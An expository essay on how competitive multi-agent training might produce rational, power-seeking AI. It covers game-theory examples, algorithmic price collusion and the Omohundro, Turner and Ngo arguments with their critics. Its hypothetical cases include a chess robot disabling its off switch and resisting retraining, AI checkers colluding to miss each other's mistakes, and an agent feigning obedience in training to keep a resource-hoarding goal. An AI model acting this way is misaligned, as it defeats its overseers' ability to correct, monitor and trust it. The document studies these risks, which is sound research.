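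Even so, everyone who plays Diplomacy or poker expects some lying. An agent that bluffs in these games has learned that certain bets or messages lead to wins, which does not show that it wants to deceive anyone elsewhere. To show that, researchers would have to find that it still deceived people outside the game, when deception no longer helped it win. Neither the negotiation experiment nor the Cicero experiment tested this, and other skills learned in hide-and-seek transferred poorly, which is a reason not to assume that deception would carry over. Cicero is more troubling as evidence about control, because its designers took specific steps to make it honest and whether they succeeded is still disputed.

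### Two learners that make each other worse off

Poker is zero-sum, but in a mixed-motive game two agents that each follow their own reward can both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the first player's payoffs, and the second player's are symmetric.

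| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, the average payoffs are

$$\text{defect: } 5p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 4p, \qquad \text{cooperate: } 3p + 0(1-p) = 3p.$$

Defecting always earns $1 + p$ more, so a learner that responds only to its own reward will drift towards defection, even against a partner that nearly always cooperates.

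Suppose two such learners both start out cooperating 90% of the time, which gives each an average reward of 2.89. Defecting earns an average of 4.6 and cooperating 2.7, so both learn to defect more often. By the time they cooperate half the time, each averages 2.25, and defecting still earns more than cooperating (3 versus 1.5). When they cooperate only 10% of the time, each averages 1.29. Both learners moved towards the action that earned more at every step, but each lost more than half its average reward.

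In most real conflicts, an agent has to learn how to cooperate or how to attack, as well as choose between them, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with two simple grid-world games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a while, leaving all the apples to its rival. Firing itself earns no points. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away, then trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination.

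When apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, the agents learned to fire often. When apples were plentiful, they fired much less, because one agent could not collect them all. When training changed how often the agents fired, they nearly always fired more.

To see whether this was a dilemma, the researchers matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones and recorded the scores. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

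Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in the second game, Wolfpack. They fired more in Gathering, probably because it is harder to aim at a moving rival than to pick up apples. In Wolfpack they cooperated more because hunting together was the harder skill. These results count against the simple fear that greater ability always makes competing agents more ruthless. However, the agents were very simple, with networks of two layers of 32 units. Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what the other might be learning.

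### What makes learners cooperate

Wolfpack also shows that changing the reward can produce cooperation. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the researchers increased that distance or the bonus for catching the prey together. In some cases they met first and then looked for the prey, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before catching it.

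This fits Sutskever's prediction that cooperation would win, but only where cooperation is well rewarded. Wolves trained with a smaller bonus for hunting together hunted alone more often.

Repeated play can also make cooperation worthwhile, because a defection now may change how the other player behaves later. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability $\delta$ of another round, and the other player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Economists call this strategy grim trigger. Against it, cooperating throughout earns $3/(1-\delta)$ on average, while defecting from the start earns $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating does at least as well if

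$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if } \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So two selfish players can sustain cooperation when they are likely enough to meet again. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that learners will find the better one. The Gathering agents met repeatedly over 1,000 steps and still learned to attack each other when apples were scarce. Patience supports cooperation in the grim trigger example, but the Gathering agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

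Competition between groups can also encourage cooperation within them. Suppose two pairs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each member of the pair with the higher combined score receives a bonus $B$, with ties settled by a coin toss. If all four players cooperate, each pair scores 6 and each player expects $3 + B/2$. A player who switches to defection gets 5, but the pair's total also falls to 5 and it loses the bonus, so cooperating is better if $B$ is greater than 4. Team games have a similar structure. The hiders in hide-and-seek shared a reward, so each gained from its partners' success. This gives agents a reason to treat their teammates well, but not the other team.

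Some researchers, including Leibo in the 2019 paper on autocurricula, saw the possibility that agents would learn to cooperate as a major attraction of multi-agent training. The field of cooperative AI now tries to design AI systems that help people and other agents solve problems of this kind. Hammond and colleagues cite several changes to agents' rewards that improved cooperation in games like Gathering, including making agents averse to unequal outcomes. They caution that such changes will be hard to rely on when competing companies build the agents, because each company chooses its own agent's objectives.

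### When cooperation is the problem

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into three kinds, according to whether the agents ought to cooperate and how far their goals agree. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. In one experiment, they trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules require drivers to move to opposite sides to make way for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

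Conflict happens when agents have partly different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Gathering is an example. The report also describes a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishery, and even the most advanced avoided collapse only 54% of the time. Language models learn from human text, so this kind of conflict can arise without agents training from scratch against each other.

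Hammond and colleagues call the third kind collusion, in which agents cooperate at someone else's expense. In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*) simulated a market in which two programs sold competing products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Each program could choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the price a monopolist would set. It could see both prices from the previous period but had no other way to communicate, and its reward was its own profit.

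The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. There were $15 \times 15 = 225$ possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, so each table had 3,375 entries. An entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future profit from choosing price $a$ after the previous prices $s$. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just used:

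$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The number $\alpha$ sets how much each result changes the estimate, and $\delta$, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first and explored less and less over time. Most runs took hundreds of thousands of periods or more to settle.

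The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the level of a perfect cartel. Two sellers reached 85% on average, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. Profits stayed much closer to the competitive level when the programs had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits. The theory of repeated games predicts this, since a seller can discourage undercutting only if it can remember a rival's price cut and respond to it.

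Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program responded with a price cut of about 13%. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. Undercutting lowered the first program's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then return to cooperation.

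*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) challenges this conclusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, found similarly high prices, and confirmed that undercutting for one period is usually unprofitable. They then switched off learning and forced one program to raise its price. This should benefit a fellow cartel member, but the other program still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices or cycle of prices from every possible starting point. A return after undercutting is therefore weak evidence of a punishment strategy, because those pairs would have returned after any disturbance.

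Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable response to each program's partner and found that it would earn 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy. These responses were longer plans for undercutting the partner, which the programs never discovered because they explored less as training went on. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a similar explanation for high prices in a mathematical model where Q-learning sellers never learn the value of undercutting their rivals.

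Some evidence for punishment remains. Calvano and colleagues found that after a small undercut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their behaviour had fully settled, as in the original experiment, the available gain fell to 10.4%. The high prices are well established, but the claim that a threat of punishment sustains them is now doubtful.

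The difference matters for the larger fear because an agent that had learned to threaten rivals could take that strategy into a new market. These programs mostly failed to transfer what they had learned. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with programs from other training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with new partners, followed by a partial recovery as the programs learned again. Each program seems to have settled into a habit that worked only with its original partner. Customers would pay high prices either way, but a shared habit is much weaker evidence of strategic skill than a learned threat would be.

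It is also unclear how often this happens in real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence businesses widely use Q-learning to set prices. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins in two-station markets rose by 28% after stations adopted adaptive pricing software. The study makes collusion plausible, but we can't tell from margins alone what the software learned.

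Hammond and colleagues also worry about collusion because several proposals for making AI safe use one AI system to check or criticise another. These proposals depend on the systems not cooperating. If the systems learn that they both earn more reward when the checker overlooks the other's mistakes, the check will fail even though nobody designed them to collude.

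## Why such agents were expected to resemble rational economic actors

A network that bluffs well in one card game, or a pricing program that keeps prices high with one partner, may have learned only a set of habits. The fear is that broad competition would turn such habits into the consistent choices of an expected-utility maximiser. Economists developed the theory of such an agent in the 1940s, and from 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the theory would describe advanced AI better than it describes people.

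### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between *lotteries*, which are options with uncertain outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Their theorem, published in 1944, rests on four conditions, or axioms, usually stated like this:

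- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

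If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a *utility function* $U$, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. For a lottery $L$ with probabilities $p_i$ and a lottery $M$ with probabilities $q_i$ over the same outcomes $x_i$,

$$L \text{ is at least as good as } M \iff \sum_i p_i\,U(x_i) \;\geq\; \sum_i q_i\,U(x_i).$$

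The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a certain $50 and a 70% chance of $100, then $50 has a utility of 0.7. The theorem implies that the agent will take a certain $50 over a 50% chance of $100, since the gamble's expected utility is only 0.5.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) recounts how Daniel Bernoulli used the same idea in 1738 to explain why nobody would pay much for a certain gamble. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 for one toss, $4 for two, $8 for three and so on. The average prize is infinite, because each possible number of tosses adds $1 to it. But the average utility can still be small if extra money matters less the more someone already has.

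The theorem requires only that the agent choose as if it calculated expected utility, whether or not it actually does. It also puts no limit on what the agent values, so an agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to collect bottle tops can both satisfy the axioms.

### Why inconsistency costs money

The usual reason for expecting an agent to satisfy the axioms is that violating them wastes resources. In a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Omohundro (2007) described an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley.

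Suppose a taxi driver charges this agent $2 a trip, and the agent considers each move worth more than that. The agent starts in Palo Alto with $60 and pays the driver to take it to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. It now has $54 and the same preferences as before, so it sets off again. After ten rounds it is still in Palo Alto and has no money left, a pattern philosophers call a *money pump*.

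Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it won't. It will pay up to $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather, so the agent is certain to lose $0.20.

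Omohundro preferred this kind of argument to the axioms themselves. An AI system that developed in some complicated way might not obey any particular axiom, he said, but each one it broke would leave it with a *vulnerability*, his term for a way the system could use up space, time, matter or energy without any benefit by its own standards. He claimed that a system with no vulnerabilities must act as an expected-utility maximiser.

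### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that any AI that pursues goals and can alter its own program has a strong reason to look for improvements, because each one helps with everything it does afterwards. It also has a reason to remove vulnerabilities, which waste resources it could use for its goals. If it keeps making these changes, it should come to resemble the rational agent of economics more and more closely, whatever its original design.

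At the Singularity Summit, Omohundro contrasted self-improvement with evolution, using the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. The bird flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered cars. A self-improving system could look for weaknesses in situations it had not yet faced, so Omohundro expected it to become much more rational than any animal.

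Omohundro then considered what a rational agent would do with almost any goal. More resources usually help it achieve the goal, so it has reason to acquire them and use them efficiently. It can't achieve much after someone switches it off, so it has reason to protect itself. These are *instrumental goals*, which the agent pursues because they help with something else. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

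Omohundro's favourite example was a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Nobody has given it a goal of surviving, but it can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. In a later talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a powerful enough version would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

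The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would set back its other goals, and show this desire to its rivals so that they would believe its threats.

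This argument assumes a system that already has goals, understands itself and can rewrite its own program. AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents had no such abilities and could not choose how training changed them. Something other than deliberate self-improvement would have to remove the inconsistencies in agents like these.

### How rivals might select for consistency

In his AGI-08 talk, Omohundro pointed out that an agent's rivals have an incentive to find its irrational choices and take its money, so other agents in a market push it towards rational behaviour. He made the same point about competing species.

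In these talks Omohundro discussed markets, evolution and self-modifying programs, but not agents that train against copies of themselves, so applying his argument to self-play is a reconstruction. If the taxi driver and the agent with circular preferences were trained together, each rewarded for the money it ends up with, the driver would become more likely to offer the next trip, because it earns money that way, and the agent would become less likely to accept, because it loses money each time. After enough games, the circular behavior should disappear, even if neither player understands what was wrong with it.

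However, Omohundro said that markets and evolution can act only on the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, and the same should be true of self-play. This fits the early Dota agent's weakness against unusual play and the pricing programs' failure to find their most profitable responses. In both cases, training stopped before rivals had found every weakness.

Much of the consistency would appear even without rivals, because training an agent to raise its average reward already closely resembles training it to maximise expected utility. Competition adds an opponent that looks for mistakes and gets better at finding them. Even a perfect version of this process would make the agent consistent only in choices that affect its score in the game, just as the driver would learn only about choices that affected their money.

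Other researchers expected rational agents because people were trying to build them. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote that AI research aimed to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which they called *machina economicus*. They thought it might be useful to reason about AI systems as perfectly rational agents even if the systems only approximated this ideal.

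Parkes and Wellman were also more hopeful about such agents than Omohundro was. Economists design rules, such as those for auctions and markets, that should produce good results when everyone acts rationally. People often don't, so they suggested that the theories behind these rules might be more relevant to AI systems than to people. On this view, a rational agent is easier to manage in one respect, because designers can work out how it will respond to incentives.

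### Why a rational agent would be hard to correct

That predictability doesn't help if the agent's best response to its designers is to stop them from interfering. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 100 more if it keeps running. It thinks there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off today. Disabling the switch would take up the time of five games. Then

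$$\text{leave the switch alone: } 0.8 \times 100 = 80, \qquad \text{disable it: } 100 - 5 = 95.$$

The robot does better by disabling the switch, and this would remain true as long as it gave up fewer than 20 games to do so. It doesn't have to fear death or be hostile to its operators to do this.

Now suppose the operators plan to retrain the robot to divide its time equally between chess and checkers. It would then win 50 games of chess and perhaps 50 of checkers. The retrained robot might consider this an excellent result, but the robot uses its present utility function to decide whether to allow the retraining, and that function gives checkers no value. It compares 50 chess wins with 95 and again has a reason to resist.

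A rational agent won't always fight its operators. If an attempt to disable the switch might fail, and failure means certain shutdown, the attempt is worth $95q$ games, where $q$ is the chance of success. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone unless $q$ is above about 84%. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro (2007) similarly said that even psychopaths behave properly in a society that reliably punishes them by more than they hope to gain. He thought people would need other AI systems to enforce such rules against powerful AI. But the agent cooperates only as long as it expects to do worse by resisting, so its good behaviour while it is weak gives operators little evidence of what it will do when it is strong.

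The calculation also depends on the agent knowing about the switch and having some way to affect it. AlphaZero's input described only the state of the board, and its only actions were legal moves, so it had no way to represent being turned off or to prevent it. The concern is about agents with much broader knowledge and more ways to act.

### A theorem about power

Omohundro's argument for these drives was informal, and some critics thought that he and others were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

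In a small example, an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a room and then settle permanently in one of two other states. Its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the best policy is to stay on. If the room led to nine states instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one-tenth of the possible assignments.

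Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it as follows:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over that distribution. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state $s$, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

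If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down always gets the reward of that one state, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there gets the higher of two random rewards. The higher reward averages 2/3, so this agent has more power.

The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose one part contains a copy of all the options in the other, with only the states renamed. Then for any distribution of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards among states favour the part with more options as favour the other. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

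The result holds only for agents with optimal policies, in environments that have a finite number of states and actions and the required symmetry. The theorem treats any other players as part of the environment, so it doesn't show how competition affects an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues left the extension to agents with imperfect, learned policies for future work. Turner takes up that problem in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

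In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that even under these conditions, the theorem falls far short of showing that AI will take power from people. An agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent could value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

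He also shows how much the result depends on counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that these states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states tells us little about what agents will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

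Finally, an agent acts on the reward function it has. In the small example, an agent that gets 3 for shutting down will shut down, even though most other reward assignments would keep it running. The share of assignments that favor staying on matters only if designers don't know which goal they will end up with and a random assignment is a reasonable guide to the possibilities. Thorstad is right that Turner and colleagues haven't shown this, and training is not random. But competitive training could make the problem worse as well as better. Games often reward agents for territory, resources and survival, so an agent trained on them may learn to pursue power even if most goals don't favor it.

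### Any behaviour can maximise some utility function

In 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised the more basic objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to every history in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. Knowing that a system maximises expected utility is therefore not enough to predict that it will seek resources or resist shutdown.

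Similarly, if the agent in the taxi enjoys the rides, it has spent its $60 on 30 trips that it wanted, and nobody has exploited it. We can call its behaviour irrational only if we assume that it cares about where it ends up and not about how it got there, and the axioms don't include that assumption.

A useful agent could follow firm rules and still be perfectly consistent. For example, a trading program might make whatever trade a profit-maximiser would make if that trade is legal, and no trade if it isn't. It would still be maximising a utility function, one that assigns value to its own conduct as well as to its profits.

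Those who still worry about rational agents can accept this and reply that practical training doesn't produce arbitrary utility functions, because a twitching robot would lose every game. Competitive training rewards results, which a game's final score measures without anyone having to judge how the agent played. Rewarding good conduct is harder because someone has to define it and check for it. This is a plausible reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but it is a claim about training and needs evidence from training, which the theorem can't provide.

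Shah's objection therefore succeeds against the short version of the argument, which infers directly that an agent nobody can exploit will seek power. It is weaker against the version based on competition, because winning a game is an outcome. It is still unclear how far an agent's concern with outcomes would extend beyond the game.

### Agents whose preferences have gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions an earlier step. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he argues that the so-called coherence theorems don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. He mainly disputes completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, because an agent may lack a preference without being indifferent.

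Suppose an agent can't rank living in San Francisco against living in Berkeley. If it were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would make it prefer that option. But it may still be unable to rank San Francisco plus $100 against Berkeley, and this seems to make it exploitable. It starts with San Francisco plus $100 and accepts a swap for Berkeley, since it doesn't consider Berkeley worse. For the same reason, it then accepts a swap from Berkeley to San Francisco without the money, losing $100 for nothing.

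Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up San Francisco plus $100, which it prefers to San Francisco alone, so it refuses the second swap. It stays in Berkeley, which it does not consider worse than what it had at the start. Its preferences still have a gap, but nobody can pump money out of it this way.

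Omohundro had anticipated an objection to completeness in his November 2007 talk. He argued that a system must be able to compare any two outcomes because it might have to choose between them. But a system can choose one outcome without preferring it to the other. The agent in Thornley's example always chooses something, and its choice depends partly on what it has turned down before.

John Wentworth and David Lorell made a better reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often gain by filling them. Suppose an agent cares about two projects and refuses any change that harms either one. It will get one of two equally likely offers. One adds 3 units to the first project and takes 1 from the second, and the other adds 3 to the second and takes 1 from the first. The agent would refuse both and gain nothing. If it commits in advance to accept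 whichever offer comes, each project gains 1 unit on average. It then acts as if it gave the projects equal weight.

This gives an agent a reason to become more like an expected-utility maximiser, but only if it can foresee such offers and commit itself to accepting them. It doesn't restore the claim that gaps in its preferences make an agent exploitable. In competitive training, a single score may close many of the gaps anyway, because every move either raises or lowers the chance of winning. The agent could still have any number of gaps in its preferences about things the score doesn't measure. In 2026, Thorstad still considers it an open question whether expected-utility maximisation describes artificial agents well.

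The question matters for shutdown. The chess robot resisted because it preferred running to being switched off. An agent with no preference between the two would lack that particular reason to give anything up to get either.

### Capable systems that are not agents

The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that advanced AI had to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which people get very broad abilities from many separate AI services. One might translate documents, another might design computer chips, and others could help develop new AI systems. Each would do a limited task and then stop. The theorem applies to something that makes choices according to its own preferences, but a large collection of services, like the departments of a government, need not have one set of preferences.

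The main reply is that people have strong economic incentives to build agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that systems able to act for themselves would outperform those that only give advice. A service that has to wait for a person to approve every step is slow, and in a fast market its owner will lose to a competitor who drops the approval step. Developers have since put a lot of effort into AI agents that can carry out long tasks, which supports this reply but doesn't show that these agents pursue one goal across all their tasks.

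Systems trained by self-play partly fit both pictures. OpenAI Five was clearly an agent within a game, since it directed all its decisions at a single result. AlphaZero also aimed to win, but someone could use it as a service that takes a chess position and returns a good move. Neither system had a goal to pursue between games. Drexler's argument shows that great ability need not come with a permanent goal. It is less reassuring about the society of agents that Sutskever imagined, because people would create that society specifically so that agents could pursue their own aims over long periods.

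### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Until recently, there was little data to inform this debate. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders.

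They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and modelled the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ as

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, for example, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts answers that the researchers held back, the more consistent the preferences are.

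Larger models were more consistent. Among the largest, preferences were circular, as in the taxi example, for fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with about 25% for random answers. The value larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

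Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more strongly opposed to AIs gaining power by coercion, and support for AIs gaining power in other ways didn't change with model size. The results therefore did not show that more consistent models had a stronger general preference for gaining power.

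These answers are harder to interpret because the researchers told the models to reply with only "A" or "B", so a model had no way to report that it couldn't rank the options. They took more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model with a gap in its preferences would also have to pick a letter. The test therefore can't distinguish complete preferences in the theorem's sense from the kind Thornley describes.

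The wording of such questions can also matter a great deal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that leading models' expressed preferences were quite unstable when the format of the questions changed. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the order, averaging the results and running other robustness checks. But averaging can produce an orderly ranking from answers that still depend on how the question is asked. A model's stated preferences in a questionnaire also may not predict what it does when given a task.

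Even if we accept all the results, they are poor evidence that competition makes agents rational, because they came from language models, not agents trained from scratch against each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences also became more alike as the models got larger, and suspected that this was because the models had learned from much the same text. People's writing contains many fairly consistent opinions about what is better than what, so a model could learn consistent preferences from it without any rival to exploit its mistakes.

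The finding closest to Omohundro's chess robot concerned changes to the models' own values. Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later reverse. Larger models rated these outcomes lower when the preference was strong. The researchers stressed that this doesn't show that current models actively resist attempts to alter their values. To resist, a model would also need to recognise an attempt to retrain it and have some way to interfere.

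## Why the reward may not settle the agent's aims, and why later training may not correct them

Omohundro's chess robot resists retraining because it already has a goal. Nobody writes a goal into an agent that learns from scratch, so applying this argument to one requires explaining where its goals would come from. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed an explanation in his 2020 essay *Multi-agent safety*.

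### From gathering food to wanting resources

Ngo imagined a large simulated world in which many agents compete and cooperate. Suppose researchers reward each agent for gathering virtual food. The food has no value to the researchers, who chose it because it makes the agents compete. To gather more, an agent might work out the simulated physics, invent a way to communicate or form a coalition. The researchers want these skills, but they reward food gathering because food is easy to count and skills are hard to recognise and reward directly.

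Ngo predicted that if general AI came about this way, its most intelligent behaviour would come mostly from the pressure that the agents put on one another, not directly from the reward. Agents rewarded for collecting water instead would still face rivals, need allies and benefit from reserves. The choice of reward would therefore give designers little control over what the agents learned to care about.

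An agent could work out in every situation whether more resources would help it get food, or it could simply seek resources whenever it saw them. The second approach takes less calculation and works equally well if resources nearly always help, in which case training would strengthen the tendency to seek resources almost every time it appeared. Ngo expected this to happen with gathering resources and building coalitions, because both are useful in almost any situation such a world would produce. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the general rule that, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce the goals that go together with reward most consistently.

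The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued, much as Omohundro did, that an agent with almost any goal would seek resources as a means to that goal. Ngo pointed out that Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that already has goals, while Ngo's own argument is about how training gives an agent its goals. The distinction matters because an agent that gathers resources only to get food should stop when they no longer bring any, but an agent that has come to value resources for themselves will carry on.

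### Why human feedback has little to judge

Designers could try to prevent this by adding a second reward that penalises bad behaviour. The backflip experiment that Sutskever described used human judgements, and it worked because a person can see whether a simulated leg has done a backflip. Ngo objected that in an open-ended simulated world it isn't clear what would count as good or bad behaviour.

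Suppose one agent raids another's food store. Among people this would be theft, but in the simulation nobody owns anything or goes hungry, and the raid may teach both agents to plan ahead, which is the purpose of the exercise. If a judge penalised every raid, that might remove the competition that makes the agents more capable, but allowing raids would let training reinforce taking things by force. The judge also can't rely on whether the agent did its job well, because gathering virtual food isn't a job that anyone needs done.

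Ngo's remedy was to use human feedback in the simulation to teach the agent to obey whatever instructions it was given. Without something like this, designers would have to wait until the agent started useful work to correct its motives.

### The chief executive

Ngo expected that second stage to be short, because an agent that had already learned to reason, remember and predict others' behaviour would need little extra training to do a real job. A short stage would be easier to supervise closely, but he worried that it would be too weak to change motives formed during the very long first stage.

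Ngo gave the example of an agent whose core motivation is to amass resources. Its developers fine-tune it to be the chief executive of a company, and they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent could give up its old motivation, or it could realise that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to act obediently until it has more power. The developers would see a good chief executive in both cases, but the agent would be dangerous in the second. Ngo thought the second more likely because it takes only one more inference, whereas the first requires training to remove a goal that it has repeatedly reinforced.

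Ngo and colleagues explain how obeying could protect the old goal. An agent that earns high reward is more likely to win its supervisors' trust, so they are more likely to deploy copies of it. High reward also makes training less likely to change the agent's goals, because training reinforces whatever led to the reward. An agent that thinks only about the present would take the resources immediately and be changed by the penalty, while one that plans far enough ahead would do what its supervisors want throughout training and keep its goal.

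To do this, the agent has to know that it is in training and roughly how training works, which Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness. A language model can learn much of this from text. An agent that had only met copies of itself would at first know nothing about supervisors or training, so fine-tuning might weaken its old motivation before the agent learned enough to hide it. Ngo's example leaves out this early period, when the agent would presumably hoard openly and be penalized.

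### Two agents with the same score

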